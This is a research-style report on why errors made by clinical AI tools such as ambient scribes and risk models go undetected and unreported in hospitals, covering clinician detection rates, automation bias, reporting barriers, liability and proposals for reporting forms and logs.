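HHS OIG reviewed the care of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether each event appeared in their incident reporting system or any other surveillance system. Replies from 154 hospitals covered 266 of the events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals had captured 94 of these events (35%) and missed 49%. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%, so the true share captured was between 35% and 51%.

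HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) gave the earlier figure, 14%, for patients who left hospital in October 2008. The increase since then may be an improvement, as TechTarget describes it, but the 2012 study counted only events captured by incident reporting systems, while the newer one counted events captured by any kind of surveillance. In the newer study, hospitals most often found the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Staff may therefore be filing reports no more often than they did in 2008.

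Hospitals were no better at capturing severe events than temporary harm, so it isn't safe to assume that the worst cases are reported. HHS OIG also counted only events that harmed someone, so these figures leave out near misses and less serious errors, which probably make up most AI errors.

### What is known about AI

The closest thing to a national figure for AI is a survey that ECRI released in August 2026 with its new reporting pathway. The 124 respondents were mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

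The survey can't provide an error rate. ECRI doesn't say how it chose the respondents, and people who had seen an AI error may have been more willing to answer. Even if the sample were random, the 31% could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction. The survey also counts people, so someone who saw one wrong note counts the same as someone who saw fifty. Only 37% of respondents had encountered ambient scribes, the tool they had encountered most, so some of those who had seen no errors may have had little contact with AI.

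The most useful number may be the 35% of respondents who couldn't say whether they had encountered a wrong output in a year, because most of the respondents are responsible for knowing about safety problems. ECRI didn't publish how many of the errors had been reported.

Two other sources allow a rough estimate for AI scribes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describe their audit of 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 simulated consultations. They found at least one verified failure in 24.8% of the notes, leaving out invented identity details and dates, which a real patient's record would have supplied. At UCSF, doctors commented on 0.93% of the visits for which a scribe drafted the note. If UCSF's scribe failed as often as those three, its doctors commented on at most

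$\frac{0.93}{24.8} \approx 4\%$

of the flawed notes. This depends heavily on how strictly someone counts errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study from five countries in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-generated notes, while clinicians who judged the same notes found them in 6.2%. Using the lower figure, UCSF's doctors could have commented on up to 15% of the flawed notes. (Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI output, and may have an interest in high error counts.) Either way, the doctors probably said nothing about most of the flawed notes, even though the comment box was in the app they were using.

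### The five steps to a usable report

An AI error has to pass five steps before an analyst can learn from it. Someone must notice the error, trace it to the AI, judge it reportable and file a report. Someone must then code the report so that a search for AI errors will find it. If *p* is the chance that an error gets through all five, then

$p = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{trace}} \times p_{\text{judge}} \times p_{\text{file}} \times p_{\text{code}}$

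where each factor is the chance of passing that step for an error that has passed the earlier ones. Because the factors multiply, five moderate losses can leave almost nothing. Researchers have studied the first step much more than the others.

### Do clinicians notice?

At the March 2026 meeting that Healthcare Innovation covered, Ratwani said that 75% of physicians missed an error in a message that AI had drafted for a patient. The figure appears to come from a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

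- One misspelled the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Five of the 20 caught the ketoacidosis error and the other 75% missed it, which matches Ratwani's figure. One physician caught all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one message containing an error. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Physicians who didn't notice an error could not have reported it.

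Twenty physicians and four errors are too few for a precise rate. A doctor who knew the child might have read the message more carefully. But Biro's team suspected that the many good drafts had made the physicians less watchful. If so, physicians could miss a larger share of a tool's errors when it rarely makes them.

Clinicians do better when their only task is to look for errors. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, gave three clinicians AI summaries alongside the source documents and asked them to highlight important content that the summaries left out. Without further help, they found 50.4% of the omissions. A language model had decided what counted as an omission, and clinicians sometimes disagree about what is important, so a few of the "missed" omissions may be matters of opinion. Each review took about 11 minutes. Checking 25 notes a day this way would take a doctor more than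 four and a half hours, which would defeat the purpose of having a scribe.

When software marked likely omissions for clinicians, the software or the clinicians identified 79.0% of the omissions, and the reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose to 60.3%, but this increase could have been due to chance.

Omissions from long records may be even harder to notice. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that a doctor can check an invented statement against its source, but must read the whole record to be sure that nothing is missing. This seems right, although the paper concedes that nobody has studied the effect of such omissions on a large scale. Fox and colleagues report that Biro's physicians caught a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of other errors. But those physicians were answering short messages,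 so they had much less to search than a doctor with ten years of hospital notes.

An automated check won't necessarily help. Fox's team tested language models that checked the note against the transcript. With eight versions of the instructions, their main model was good at detecting added or altered content but little better than chance at detecting omissions. The best approach was to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. This flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of the notes without one. A second model, from Google, did better with the ordinary instructions but was also much weaker on omissions than on other errors.

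Whether an error is noticed also depends on who reads the note. Two of the three scribes in the audit sometimes recorded a physical examination in the notes of a telephone consultation. The doctor who took the call could see that this was impossible, but a colleague who opened the record a month later might not know that the patient had phoned.

### How a wrong suggestion changes the clinician's answer

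Automation bias can also lead clinicians to adopt the AI's error as their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of this, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked. They believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

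| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Real software may not be wrong as often as 12 times in 40, so the exact percentages don't apply in practice. But the effect is very large, and it makes an AI error hard to find later. If the radiologist adopts the wrong category, the report will match the software's output, and comparing them won't reveal the error. When the cancer appears a year later, the hospital will see it as a diagnosis the radiologist missed.

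Clinicians can read a scan correctly and still follow an AI's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast imaging simulation, residents saw wrong risk estimates from an AI. They changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly. For example, a resident might correctly judge a lump suspicious but recommend a follow-up scan instead of a biopsy because the AI gave a low risk.

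Training doesn't fully protect against it either. In a trial summarized in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions scored significantly lower than those who received error-free ones. The trial didn't test whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

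All of these experiments took place outside ordinary care. *From authoring to editing* points out that published studies of AI scribes in clinics mostly measure the time saved and the burden on doctors. Those measures don't show whether doctors catch the errors, so it is unknown how often doctors notice them in a busy clinic.

### Why people blame something else

Someone who notices a problem can report it as an AI error only if they also connect it with the AI, and often a more familiar explanation is available.

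The familiar explanation for an error in an AI scribe's note is that the doctor signed it without checking it properly. Investigators may be tempted to stop there because this is true, but the scribe produced the error and will keep making it.

When a prediction model makes an error, clinicians can mistake the resulting harm for the normal course of the disease. If a sepsis model gives a patient a falsely low score, the nurse may check on the patient every four hours instead of every hour. If the patient then deteriorates between checks, the team may conclude that the infection progressed unusually fast. Nobody notices the error, because a falsely low score looks the same as a correct one. Hospitals told HHS OIG that they hadn't investigated some harm events because they considered them known complications or risks of treatment. They could easily view a case of sepsis the same way.

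*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a review of such reports, lists failure to connect an adverse event with a device among the reasons for poor reporting about medical devices in general. That connection can be harder to make with AI, which may be built into the electronic record, than with a pump at the bedside. Economou said that in many settings there is no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system.

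Better records could solve part of the problem. If the record kept the scribe's draft alongside the signed note, the colleague who found "daily" could see in a few seconds whether it came from the scribe or the clinician. For the sepsis model, the hospital would still have to compare many patients' scores with their outcomes.

### Reportable, filed and findable

The 2012 HHS OIG study separates the next two steps, which are seeing an event as reportable and then reporting it. Administrators said that staff didn't see 61% of all harm events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report but hadn't reported this time. Staff therefore saw 39% of the events as reportable and reported 14%, or about 36% of those they thought they should report.

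The newer study found similar reasons. Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for another 18% it wasn't standard practice at the hospital to record them. If staff don't count some injuries as harm, they are even less likely to count a wrong dose that a doctor deletes from a draft.

Some clinicians tell a colleague about an error but never file a report. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (2026), a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical records, found that respondents preferred to report incidents to colleagues and supervisors rather than to the IT department or through the formal reporting system. An AI error might therefore be well known on one ward while the safety office has no record of it.

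Finally, errors can be lost after someone reports them, when hospitals classify the reports. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (2026) gives the example of duplicate drug orders in electronic ordering systems. Some hospitals classify these as medication incidents and others as technology incidents, and neither label covers the mixture of software, workflow and human action behind them. The scribe's wrong dose could likewise be classified as a medication incident, and a search for AI errors might then miss it.

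Even a well-coded report may not be investigated or reported outside the hospital. HHS OIG had enough information to tell what hospitals did after 48 of the captured events. Hospitals investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, and they reported five.

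### From 500 errors to six reports

This example uses invented rates to show how the losses could add up at one hospital. The first rate is close to what Biro's team found, but nobody has measured the others for AI.

| Step | Chance of passing | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes errors in a month | | 500 |
| Someone notices | 30% | 150 |
| They trace the error to the AI | 40% | 60 |
| They judge it reportable | 50% | 30 |
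| They file a report | 40% | 12 |
| Someone codes it as involving AI | 50% | 6 |

No single step looks disastrous, but the safety office can find only six reports, or 1.2% of the errors. An executive who saw "six AI incidents this month" might reasonably feel reassured.

Now suppose that a year later the AI makes 1,000 errors a month. Staff have got used to it, check less carefully, and notice only 15% of them. If the other rates stay the same, the number of reports is

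$1000 \times 0.15 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 6$

The number of reports hasn't changed, although errors have doubled and the number that nobody notices has risen from 350 to 850 a month. If the scribe drafted as many notes as before, the number of reports per note would be flat too, so the hospital would have to check a sample of notes to detect the rise in errors.

A change in reporting can mislead in the other direction. If the hospital starts to code every AI report correctly, the count rises from six to 12 even though the number of errors hasn't changed. Someone who didn't know about the change might conclude that the AI had become twice as dangerous.

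The example also unrealistically assumes that every error is equally likely to be reported. Suppose that 100 of the original 500 errors are glaring, such as a nonsensical drug name, and staff notice 90% of them. The other 400 are plausible, such as a normal heart examination that nobody performed, and staff notice 15%. Staff then notice 90 glaring errors and 60 plausible ones, the same total of 150 as before. If noticed errors of both kinds are equally likely to pass the later steps, about 60% of the reports will describe glaring errors, although these make up 20% of the original errors.

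Some errors are probably more likely than others to be lost at the later steps. A nonsensical drug name is easy to blame on the software, but a doctor who reads a colleague's note describing a heart examination that never happened may assume that the colleague performed it. Alignment-relevant failures tend to look plausible, so reports probably understate them more than they understate AI errors in general.

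## Why do clinicians not report the errors they notice?

Some clinicians notice that an AI scribe has recorded a heart examination nobody performed, but don't tell anyone who could fix the scribe. Underreporting is much older than AI. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026), about 45% of health professionals have encountered an adverse event involving a medical device, but only about 17% have ever reported one. Results varied widely between studies, and the two figures come from slightly different sets of studies, but they suggest that perhaps four in ten of the people who saw an event ever reported one.

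### The usual reasons

Fear is the reason researchers mention most. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed 110 articles that mentioned barriers to reporting 748 times. Fear of the consequences accounted for 161 of these, the reporting process for 110, and the characteristics of the incident for 92. The fears included lawsuits (30 mentions), blame (24), other people's judgement (22), damaged relationships (12) and damaged careers (10). But the barriers researchers mention most may not be the ones that stop most clinicians from reporting.

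Surveys of clinicians differ on which barriers matter most. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* (2022) covered about 5,800 junior doctors, and *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* (2023) covered 211 cancer care workers.

| Barrier | Japanese residents | Oncology staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting takes too long | 45.1% | 33.6% |
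| No feedback | 9.8% | 33.6% |
| Reporting improves little or nothing | 6.6% | 30.3% |
| Punishment or legal action | 6.3% | 59.2% |

The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap in the last row. The Japanese survey asked whether residents felt they would be punished, while the oncology survey asked whether staff were worried about legal action, and people often worry about things they don't expect to happen. The workplaces may also differ, in which case no single ranking holds everywhere. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait* (2021), for example, lack of feedback (31.3%) and long, complex forms (30.3%) discouraged almost equal shares of staff from reporting.

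In the Japanese results, residents who had not filed a report were much more likely not to know the procedure than those who had (28.9% against 5.6%). Those who had filed one were more likely to complain about the time it took (51.9% against 39.1%) and the lack of feedback (12.6% against 7.4%). Perhaps not knowing the procedure keeps residents from filing a first report, and the time and lack of feedback discourage them from filing another.

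Many clinicians also don't think a small or harmless error is worth reporting. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (2025) cites a survey of 229 Jordanian nurses in which about half thought a medication error had to be "serious" to be reported. In *Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital* (2025), only 22.1% of staff said they would consistently document an error that someone caught before it reached the patient. Most errors that doctors correct in AI drafts are also caught before they reach the patient.

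In the Kenyan study, 64.4% of the 90 doctors who had encountered an error in the past two years had reported one informally, for example by telling someone. Only 24.4% had used the official form, compared with 72.9% of nurses. This difference matters for AI scribes because doctors are their main users.

Some clinicians believe that reporting does no good. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (2025) describes focus groups with 52 staff at an English mental health and community trust. The staff named time as the biggest barrier to reporting and resented retyping information that another system already held. Many also thought reports were mainly for deciding whom to blame.

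The people who handle the reports also have too little time. According to *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025), they are often unit managers with several other duties, and some compile statistics by hand or print out the reports because the software is slow. They could easily fail to reply to a nurse without meaning to ignore the report.

### What AI adds

A doctor who notices that an AI scribe has written "daily" instead of "weekly" in a draft note can correct it in about five seconds. Reporting the error might take five minutes and would mainly help other doctors' patients, since the correction has already protected the doctor's own. Suppose the scribe makes this mistake 20 times a month across a health system, and each report has a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a repair. One report would then prevent an average of 0.4 wrong entries a month, or about five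 a year. That makes the report well worth the time for the health system, but the doctor who writes it finishes work five minutes later and sees little of the benefit.

Correcting the AI can also become routine. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026) analysed what clinicians wrote online about AI scribes. One clinician described reviewing every note and correcting mistakes, missing details and dates. Someone who does this 20 times a day will probably stop thinking of each correction as an incident to report.

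When an AI gives a wrong probability, even a nurse who suspects the error will find it hard to report, because one patient's outcome can't show that the probability was wrong. The nurse can check a dose against the prescription but has nothing to check the probability against. A careful nurse might say nothing rather than make a complaint they can't support.

Clinicians who want to report an error may not know where to send the report. Most reporting forms have no field for AI, and the correct channel may depend on whether the tool is legally a medical device. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025) describes a European Society of Radiology survey in which only 29% of respondents who used AI devices felt familiar with the EU's device regulation and its rules on monitoring products after sale. Radiology has more authorized AI than any other specialty, so clinicians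 in other fields are probably even less familiar with these rules.

Reporting an error in a signed note also means revealing that the doctor who signed it missed the error. If the AI scribe wrongly wrote "daily", the doctor has to admit the oversight to report it, and a colleague who reports it has to expose the doctor. A nurse can report a flat battery in a wristband scanner without admitting a mistake or accusing anyone.

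### What clinicians have said about reporting AI errors

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in spring 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Several said it was hard to get colleagues to record AI errors consistently, even with an on-screen button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, because it meant extra work with little incentive. One pointed out that vendors sell AI as a way to reduce radiologists' work, so asking for a click on every scan defeats the purpose.

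Another radiologist wanted someone to define an "AI adverse event" and set up a way to report one to the vendor. That radiologist's vendor had provided no way to give feedback.

Chow and colleagues don't list fear of blame as a difficulty. This may be because a radiologist who clicks "disagree" is reporting the software's mistake, not their own. But the interviews were about monitoring AI in general, and ten of the 16 radiologists weren't monitoring any at the time. Chow also worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the radiologists interviewed, which may have affected what they said.

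*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 109 people in one Romanian university's hospitals, clinics and academic departments between February and May 2026. Of them, 39.4% had witnessed an AI error or near miss. The survey measured "reporting readiness" on a five-point scale, based on whether people felt they had access to reporting channels, templates and oversight. Nurses had the lowest average (2.6), and legal and compliance staff had the highest (3.6).

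People who had witnessed an AI error felt more ready to report errors than those who hadn't (3.2 against 2.8). They were also more inclined to change their practice to protect themselves legally (3.6 against 3.2). Seeing an error may teach people how to report one but also give them reasons not to. Or cautious, well-informed people may be better at noticing errors.

There is little direct evidence about AI. These two studies cover 125 people, some of whom aren't clinicians, and neither measured how often participants reported the AI errors they noticed.

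### Who is liable for an AI error?

Clinicians have some legal reason to worry about blame. In the United States, an injured patient can try to sue the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the AI. A malpractice claim depends on whether the doctor's care met the accepted standard, and a doctor who signed a wrong note is an obvious person to sue. Suing the company can be harder. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, said that patients may struggle to show that the product was at fault, to learn how it works internally, or to prove that it caused the harm. The doctor, hospital and company may also blame one another.

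*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Most clinical AI also leaves the final decision to a doctor, so other developers could try this defense, though courts elsewhere may not accept it.

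Contracts can shift even more of the risk to health care providers. At the meeting that Healthcare Innovation covered, Ratwani said that vendors of electronic health records typically include a "hold-harmless" clause, in which the customer agrees not to hold the vendor responsible for harm. He saw something similar happening with AI, as states pass rules that put the burden on providers. He wants vendors and providers to share responsibility so that both have a reason to make the technology safe.

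The American Medical Association (AMA) made a similar case in a brief published in October 2026. The brief gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the barrier between AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. In these clauses, one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses, so a hospital could end up paying for a vendor's mistake.

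In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended when it injures a patient. Under its policy, a hospital or other organization that requires the use of a particular AI product should be responsible for the resulting harm, Bettelheim and Owens report. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA presents its framework as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation, but it also represents physicians, who would be sued less often.

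The law may change without the AMA's help. Some plaintiffs argue that medical AI is a product subject to strict liability, which means the maker of a defective product pays even if it wasn't careless. Early court decisions haven't settled the question, according to the law firm HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. Popa and colleagues note that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so responsibility in the EU still depends largely on national law.

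*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025) found that most patients surveyed (64.1%) held physicians responsible for medical errors linked to AI scribes, while 24.3% named vendors and 10.7% named hospitals.

These arrangements discourage reporting. If the doctor and hospital bear the cost of an AI error, a report linking it to a patient's injury may help someone sue them. If the vendor bore more of the cost, a report that the scribe wrote "daily" could help the doctor's defense.

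But the AMA's proposal might not protect the doctors who have the most reason to stay silent. A scribe's intended use normally includes checking the note before signing it, so a doctor who skimmed the note and missed "daily" arguably didn't use the scribe as intended and might get no protection. If hospitals are made responsible for AI that they require doctors to use, the hospitals could also have a reason to leave AI out of their safety reports.

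The law could sometimes make reporting the safer choice. According to the AMA, the final version of a federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor who reported that a model seemed to underestimate risk in Black patients would have a record of making such an effort.

### Fear, effort or futility?

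If fear is the main barrier, legal protection should increase reporting. If it's effort, shorter forms should help, and if it's the belief that nothing will change, feedback should. As a simplification, suppose that a clinician reports an error when

$p \times b > c + f$

where *p* is the chance, as the clinician sees it, that the report will lead to an improvement, *b* is how much the clinician would value that improvement, *c* is the effort of reporting, and *f* is the expected cost of being blamed. Nobody works this out on a ward, but the formula shows why the most common complaint in a survey may not point to the best remedy.

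Suppose that *p* is 2%, *b* is 100, *c* is 3 and *f* is 4. The expected benefit is 2, while effort and fear add up to 7, so the clinician stays silent. Fear is the larger of the two, but removing it completely would not be enough, because the effort of 3 would still exceed the benefit of 2. Raising *p* to 8% would be enough on its own, because the benefit would then be 8. With different numbers, protection or a shorter form might work better.

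#### Protection from blame

*Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* reports on 291 staff at an Ethiopian hospital. Those who feared a legal penalty had about 0.3 times the odds of reporting incidents compared with those who didn't, which supports the case for legal protection for staff who report. But the odds ratio was also about 0.3 for staff who felt they got no feedback, so the study can't show which barrier matters more. It also can't show that removing either barrier would increase reporting, because it compared different people at one time.

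American experience suggests that legal protection alone isn't enough to get clinicians to report errors. Federal law has protected analysis sent to patient safety organizations since 2005, and physicians still rarely use reporting systems. But the law doesn't protect the signed note, and doctors may worry more about their employer or colleagues than about a court.

Hospitals can reduce that worry through a *just culture*, in which managers don't punish honest mistakes but do hold people responsible for reckless conduct. A common test is whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. For example, a hospital should change the labels if a nurse misreads one of two nearly identical ones, but it should discipline a nurse who comes to work drunk.

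It is harder to judge a doctor who signs an AI note without reading it, which a manager might reasonably call a violation. But in the simulation by Biro's team, nearly every physician sent at least one AI-drafted message with an error in it, so by the colleague test, missing such an error is usually an honest mistake. A hospital that wants reports about AI could tell its doctors this in advance, so that a doctor who finds an error in a note they have already signed doesn't have to guess how a manager will react.

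#### Easier forms

*Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* recommends letting physicians report problems from inside the electronic record, with a screenshot and technical details attached. This would suit AI well because the software could supply details the doctor doesn't know, such as its version. AI could also help people write reports. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* (2026) describes one such tool, but evaluates only whether the tool's content is relevant and appropriate, not whether nurses file more reports.

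An easy way to report errors may not be enough to get clinicians to use it. UCSF's doctors rarely used the comment box in the AI scribe's app, while the UC Davis volunteers, whom researchers asked directly, raised concerns far more often.

#### Feedback and reminders

*Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) describes a hospital medicine service that increased its physicians' reporting of suspected diagnostic errors by giving them reminders, scheduled time to reflect on their cases, and monthly progress reports. The scheduled time reduced the effort of reporting and the progress reports provided feedback, so it's impossible to tell which increased reporting more. The review doesn't list legal protection as part of the intervention. This suggests that fear doesn't always prevent reporting, even of diagnostic errors, which people often attribute to a doctor's skill or intellect.

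This approach should carry over to AI fairly well. A department could set aside ten minutes at a monthly meeting for doctors to describe what their AI scribe got wrong. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that regular feedback keeps people reporting, and that without it they drift back to their old routine. Some departments already let radiologists flag AI errors through a QR code or a separate folder. Local AI leads, who have paid time for the work, then review the cases and tell everyone what causes the software to make mistakes.

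Useful feedback may be harder to provide for AI than for other equipment. A hospital can tell a nurse who reported uncharged scanners that it has assigned someone to charge them. If an AI scribe's error comes from the model, the hospital may have to wait for the vendor to explain it, and the vendor may never do so. The hospital could still tell the doctor who reported the error how many other doctors had noticed it, which would at least show that someone had read the report.

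#### Training

Ethiopian staff trained in incident reporting had 3.6 times the odds of reporting, though the plausible range is 1.15 to 11.45. Staff who already cared about reporting may also have been more likely to seek training. *Do specialty registrars change their attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards reporting incidents* (2010) studied trainee doctors who took a patient safety course. Reports were still missing afterwards, and the paper suggests that a course may have less effect if only a few members of a team attend.

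Knowing the law seems to help a little in getting people to report AI errors. In the Romanian survey, people who knew more about responsibility for these errors also tended to feel readier to report them. The correlation was 0.27 after adjusting for profession, so knowledge accounts for only about 7% of the differences in readiness.

#### Before and after the signature

The strongest barrier probably depends on when someone notices the error. A doctor who corrects a draft before signing the note has little to fear, having done nothing wrong, and is more likely to stay silent because reporting takes effort and seems futile. Hospitals could respond by regularly asking doctors about their drafts and telling them what happened as a result. Once a doctor has signed the note, reporting the error also means admitting a mistake or exposing a colleague's, and fear probably matters much more. A shorter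 form wouldn't help much at that point unless the hospital also made clear that it wouldn't punish an honest oversight.

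## What should a report contain, and who should receive it?

A form short enough for a busy doctor can easily leave out details about an AI error that an investigator needs. Much of this information, such as the software version, is already stored electronically, so the doctor shouldn't have to type it. People have to supply the rest, and how openly they write depends on who will read the report.

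### Which fields expose which failures

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose 12 fields for reports of AI incidents. Each could help to expose a different kind of problem.

| Field | What it could help to expose |
|---|---|
| Product and version | A silent update, if errors begin when the version changes |
| Intended use | Use on patients or tasks the product wasn't built for |
| Clinical setting | Faults that occur only with one clinic's equipment or patients |
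| State of the input | Missing or poor data, such as a renamed blood test or a noisy recording |
| Output and its uncertainty | Fabrication, omission and false confidence |
| User's response | Automation bias, if clinicians keep accepting wrong outputs |
| Later action | Errors that changed a patient's treatment |
| Severity | Errors that need investigation first |
| Affected subgroup | Worse performance for some groups of patients |
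| Corrective action | Repairs that didn't work |
| Recurrence | A systematic fault, as opposed to a one-off slip |
| Denominator | Whether more reports mean more errors or just more use |

Nobody has yet tested the list in practice, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin ask for a denominator only where someone can define one.

The list also lacks a field for what the clinician wanted from the particular output, which matters for alignment-relevant failures. "Intended use" covers only what the product is for. Suppose an AI scribe records a normal heart examination that nobody performed, and the doctor deletes it. The output field would contain an ordinary sentence, and the severity field would probably say "no harm". The report would show that the tool had departed from the doctor's intention only if the doctor added something like "I didn't examine the heart, so this should be blank". Adding the question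 "What should the output have been?" would capture that.

### What the software can record by itself

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a standard format for software to log each use of a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields: a header with the time and an identifying number, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's internal steps, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. The software opens a record when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model crashes. The software can add outcomes and feedback days later under the same number.

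A report button could use that number to attach the version, prompt and output automatically. If the log also covered later changes to the draft, the button could attach the clinician's edits too. The clinician would only have to add what the software hasn't recorded.

A test in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, shows how clinicians' reports and system logs can complement each other. Clinicians there complained that a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure raised many alarms just after patients arrived. Noori and colleagues checked the logs for 212 admissions and found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, so they didn't help identify the sicker patients. The unit stopped sending first-hour alarms to doctors, who already pay close attention to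 new patients.

Some facts are never in the log. A scribe's recording can show whether the doctor said "weekly" or "daily", but not whether the doctor examined a foot without saying so, why the doctor trusted the draft, or whether the patient took the extra tablets. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on redesigning hospital reporting, points out that witnesses can describe the conditions that led to an incident, but might soon forget them if they don't report them. So the clinician's part of the report should be quick enough to fill in on the spot, and it needn't be thorough. According to *Analysis of health care professionals’ incident reports on medical devices in Croatia*, a report needs only enough information to trigger an investigation.

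Here is how a short form might look for the scribe that wrote "daily" instead of "weekly". The details are invented.

| Item | Who supplies it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Software | Ambient scribe 4.2, installed nine days earlier |
| Input | Software | Link to the recording; two people talking at once |
| Output | Software | "Take one tablet daily"; no warning of uncertainty |
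| Edits | Software | None; doctor signed 25 seconds after opening the draft |
| Denominator | Software | 10,400 notes drafted by this version |
| What is wrong? | Colleague | The note has a daily dose, but the prescription is weekly |
| What should the output have been? | Colleague | "Take one tablet weekly" |
| What happened to the patient? | Colleague | Took one tablet, as prescribed, and is well |
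| Have you seen this before? | Colleague | No |
| Severity, subgroup, recurrence, correction | Safety office | Near miss; search other notes for this drug |

The colleague answers four questions, which might take a minute. They don't have to know that the scribe caused the error, because the software has attached the draft.

### The privacy cost of keeping inputs

Keeping an AI scribe's input means storing a recording of a private conversation. Patients tell doctors about drug use, abuse and affairs, and the recording can leak. Even simple uses of AI produce a lot of data. A MedLog test in New York that involved predicting whether patients would attend their appointments created 2.9 million records on about 791,000 people in 244 days.

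Noori and colleagues suggest keeping a compact record of every use and saving the details only for some, such as a random sample, high-risk cases, or uses in the period after a major update. For a large input such as a scan, the log can hold a link instead of a copy. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to export only the minimum data needed and to forbid recipients from working out whose data it is. That is sensible, although a patient's voice may still identify them after their name is removed from a recording.

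Random sampling protects privacy but works badly for investigating reports. If a hospital keeps 5% of its recordings, 95% of reported errors will have no recording. It might be better to keep every recording for 30 days and save one for longer only when someone files a report about it. A hospital whose scribe drafts 10,000 notes a month would then hold about 10,000 recordings at any time, plus a few saved for longer. Investigators would still lose the recordings for errors discovered after 30 days.

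The log can also expose clinicians. An entry such as "Signed 25 seconds after opening the draft" helps explain the error, but a manager could use it to discipline the doctor, and a patient's lawyer could use it as evidence. If a hospital uses its logs to discipline doctors, they have another reason not to report errors.

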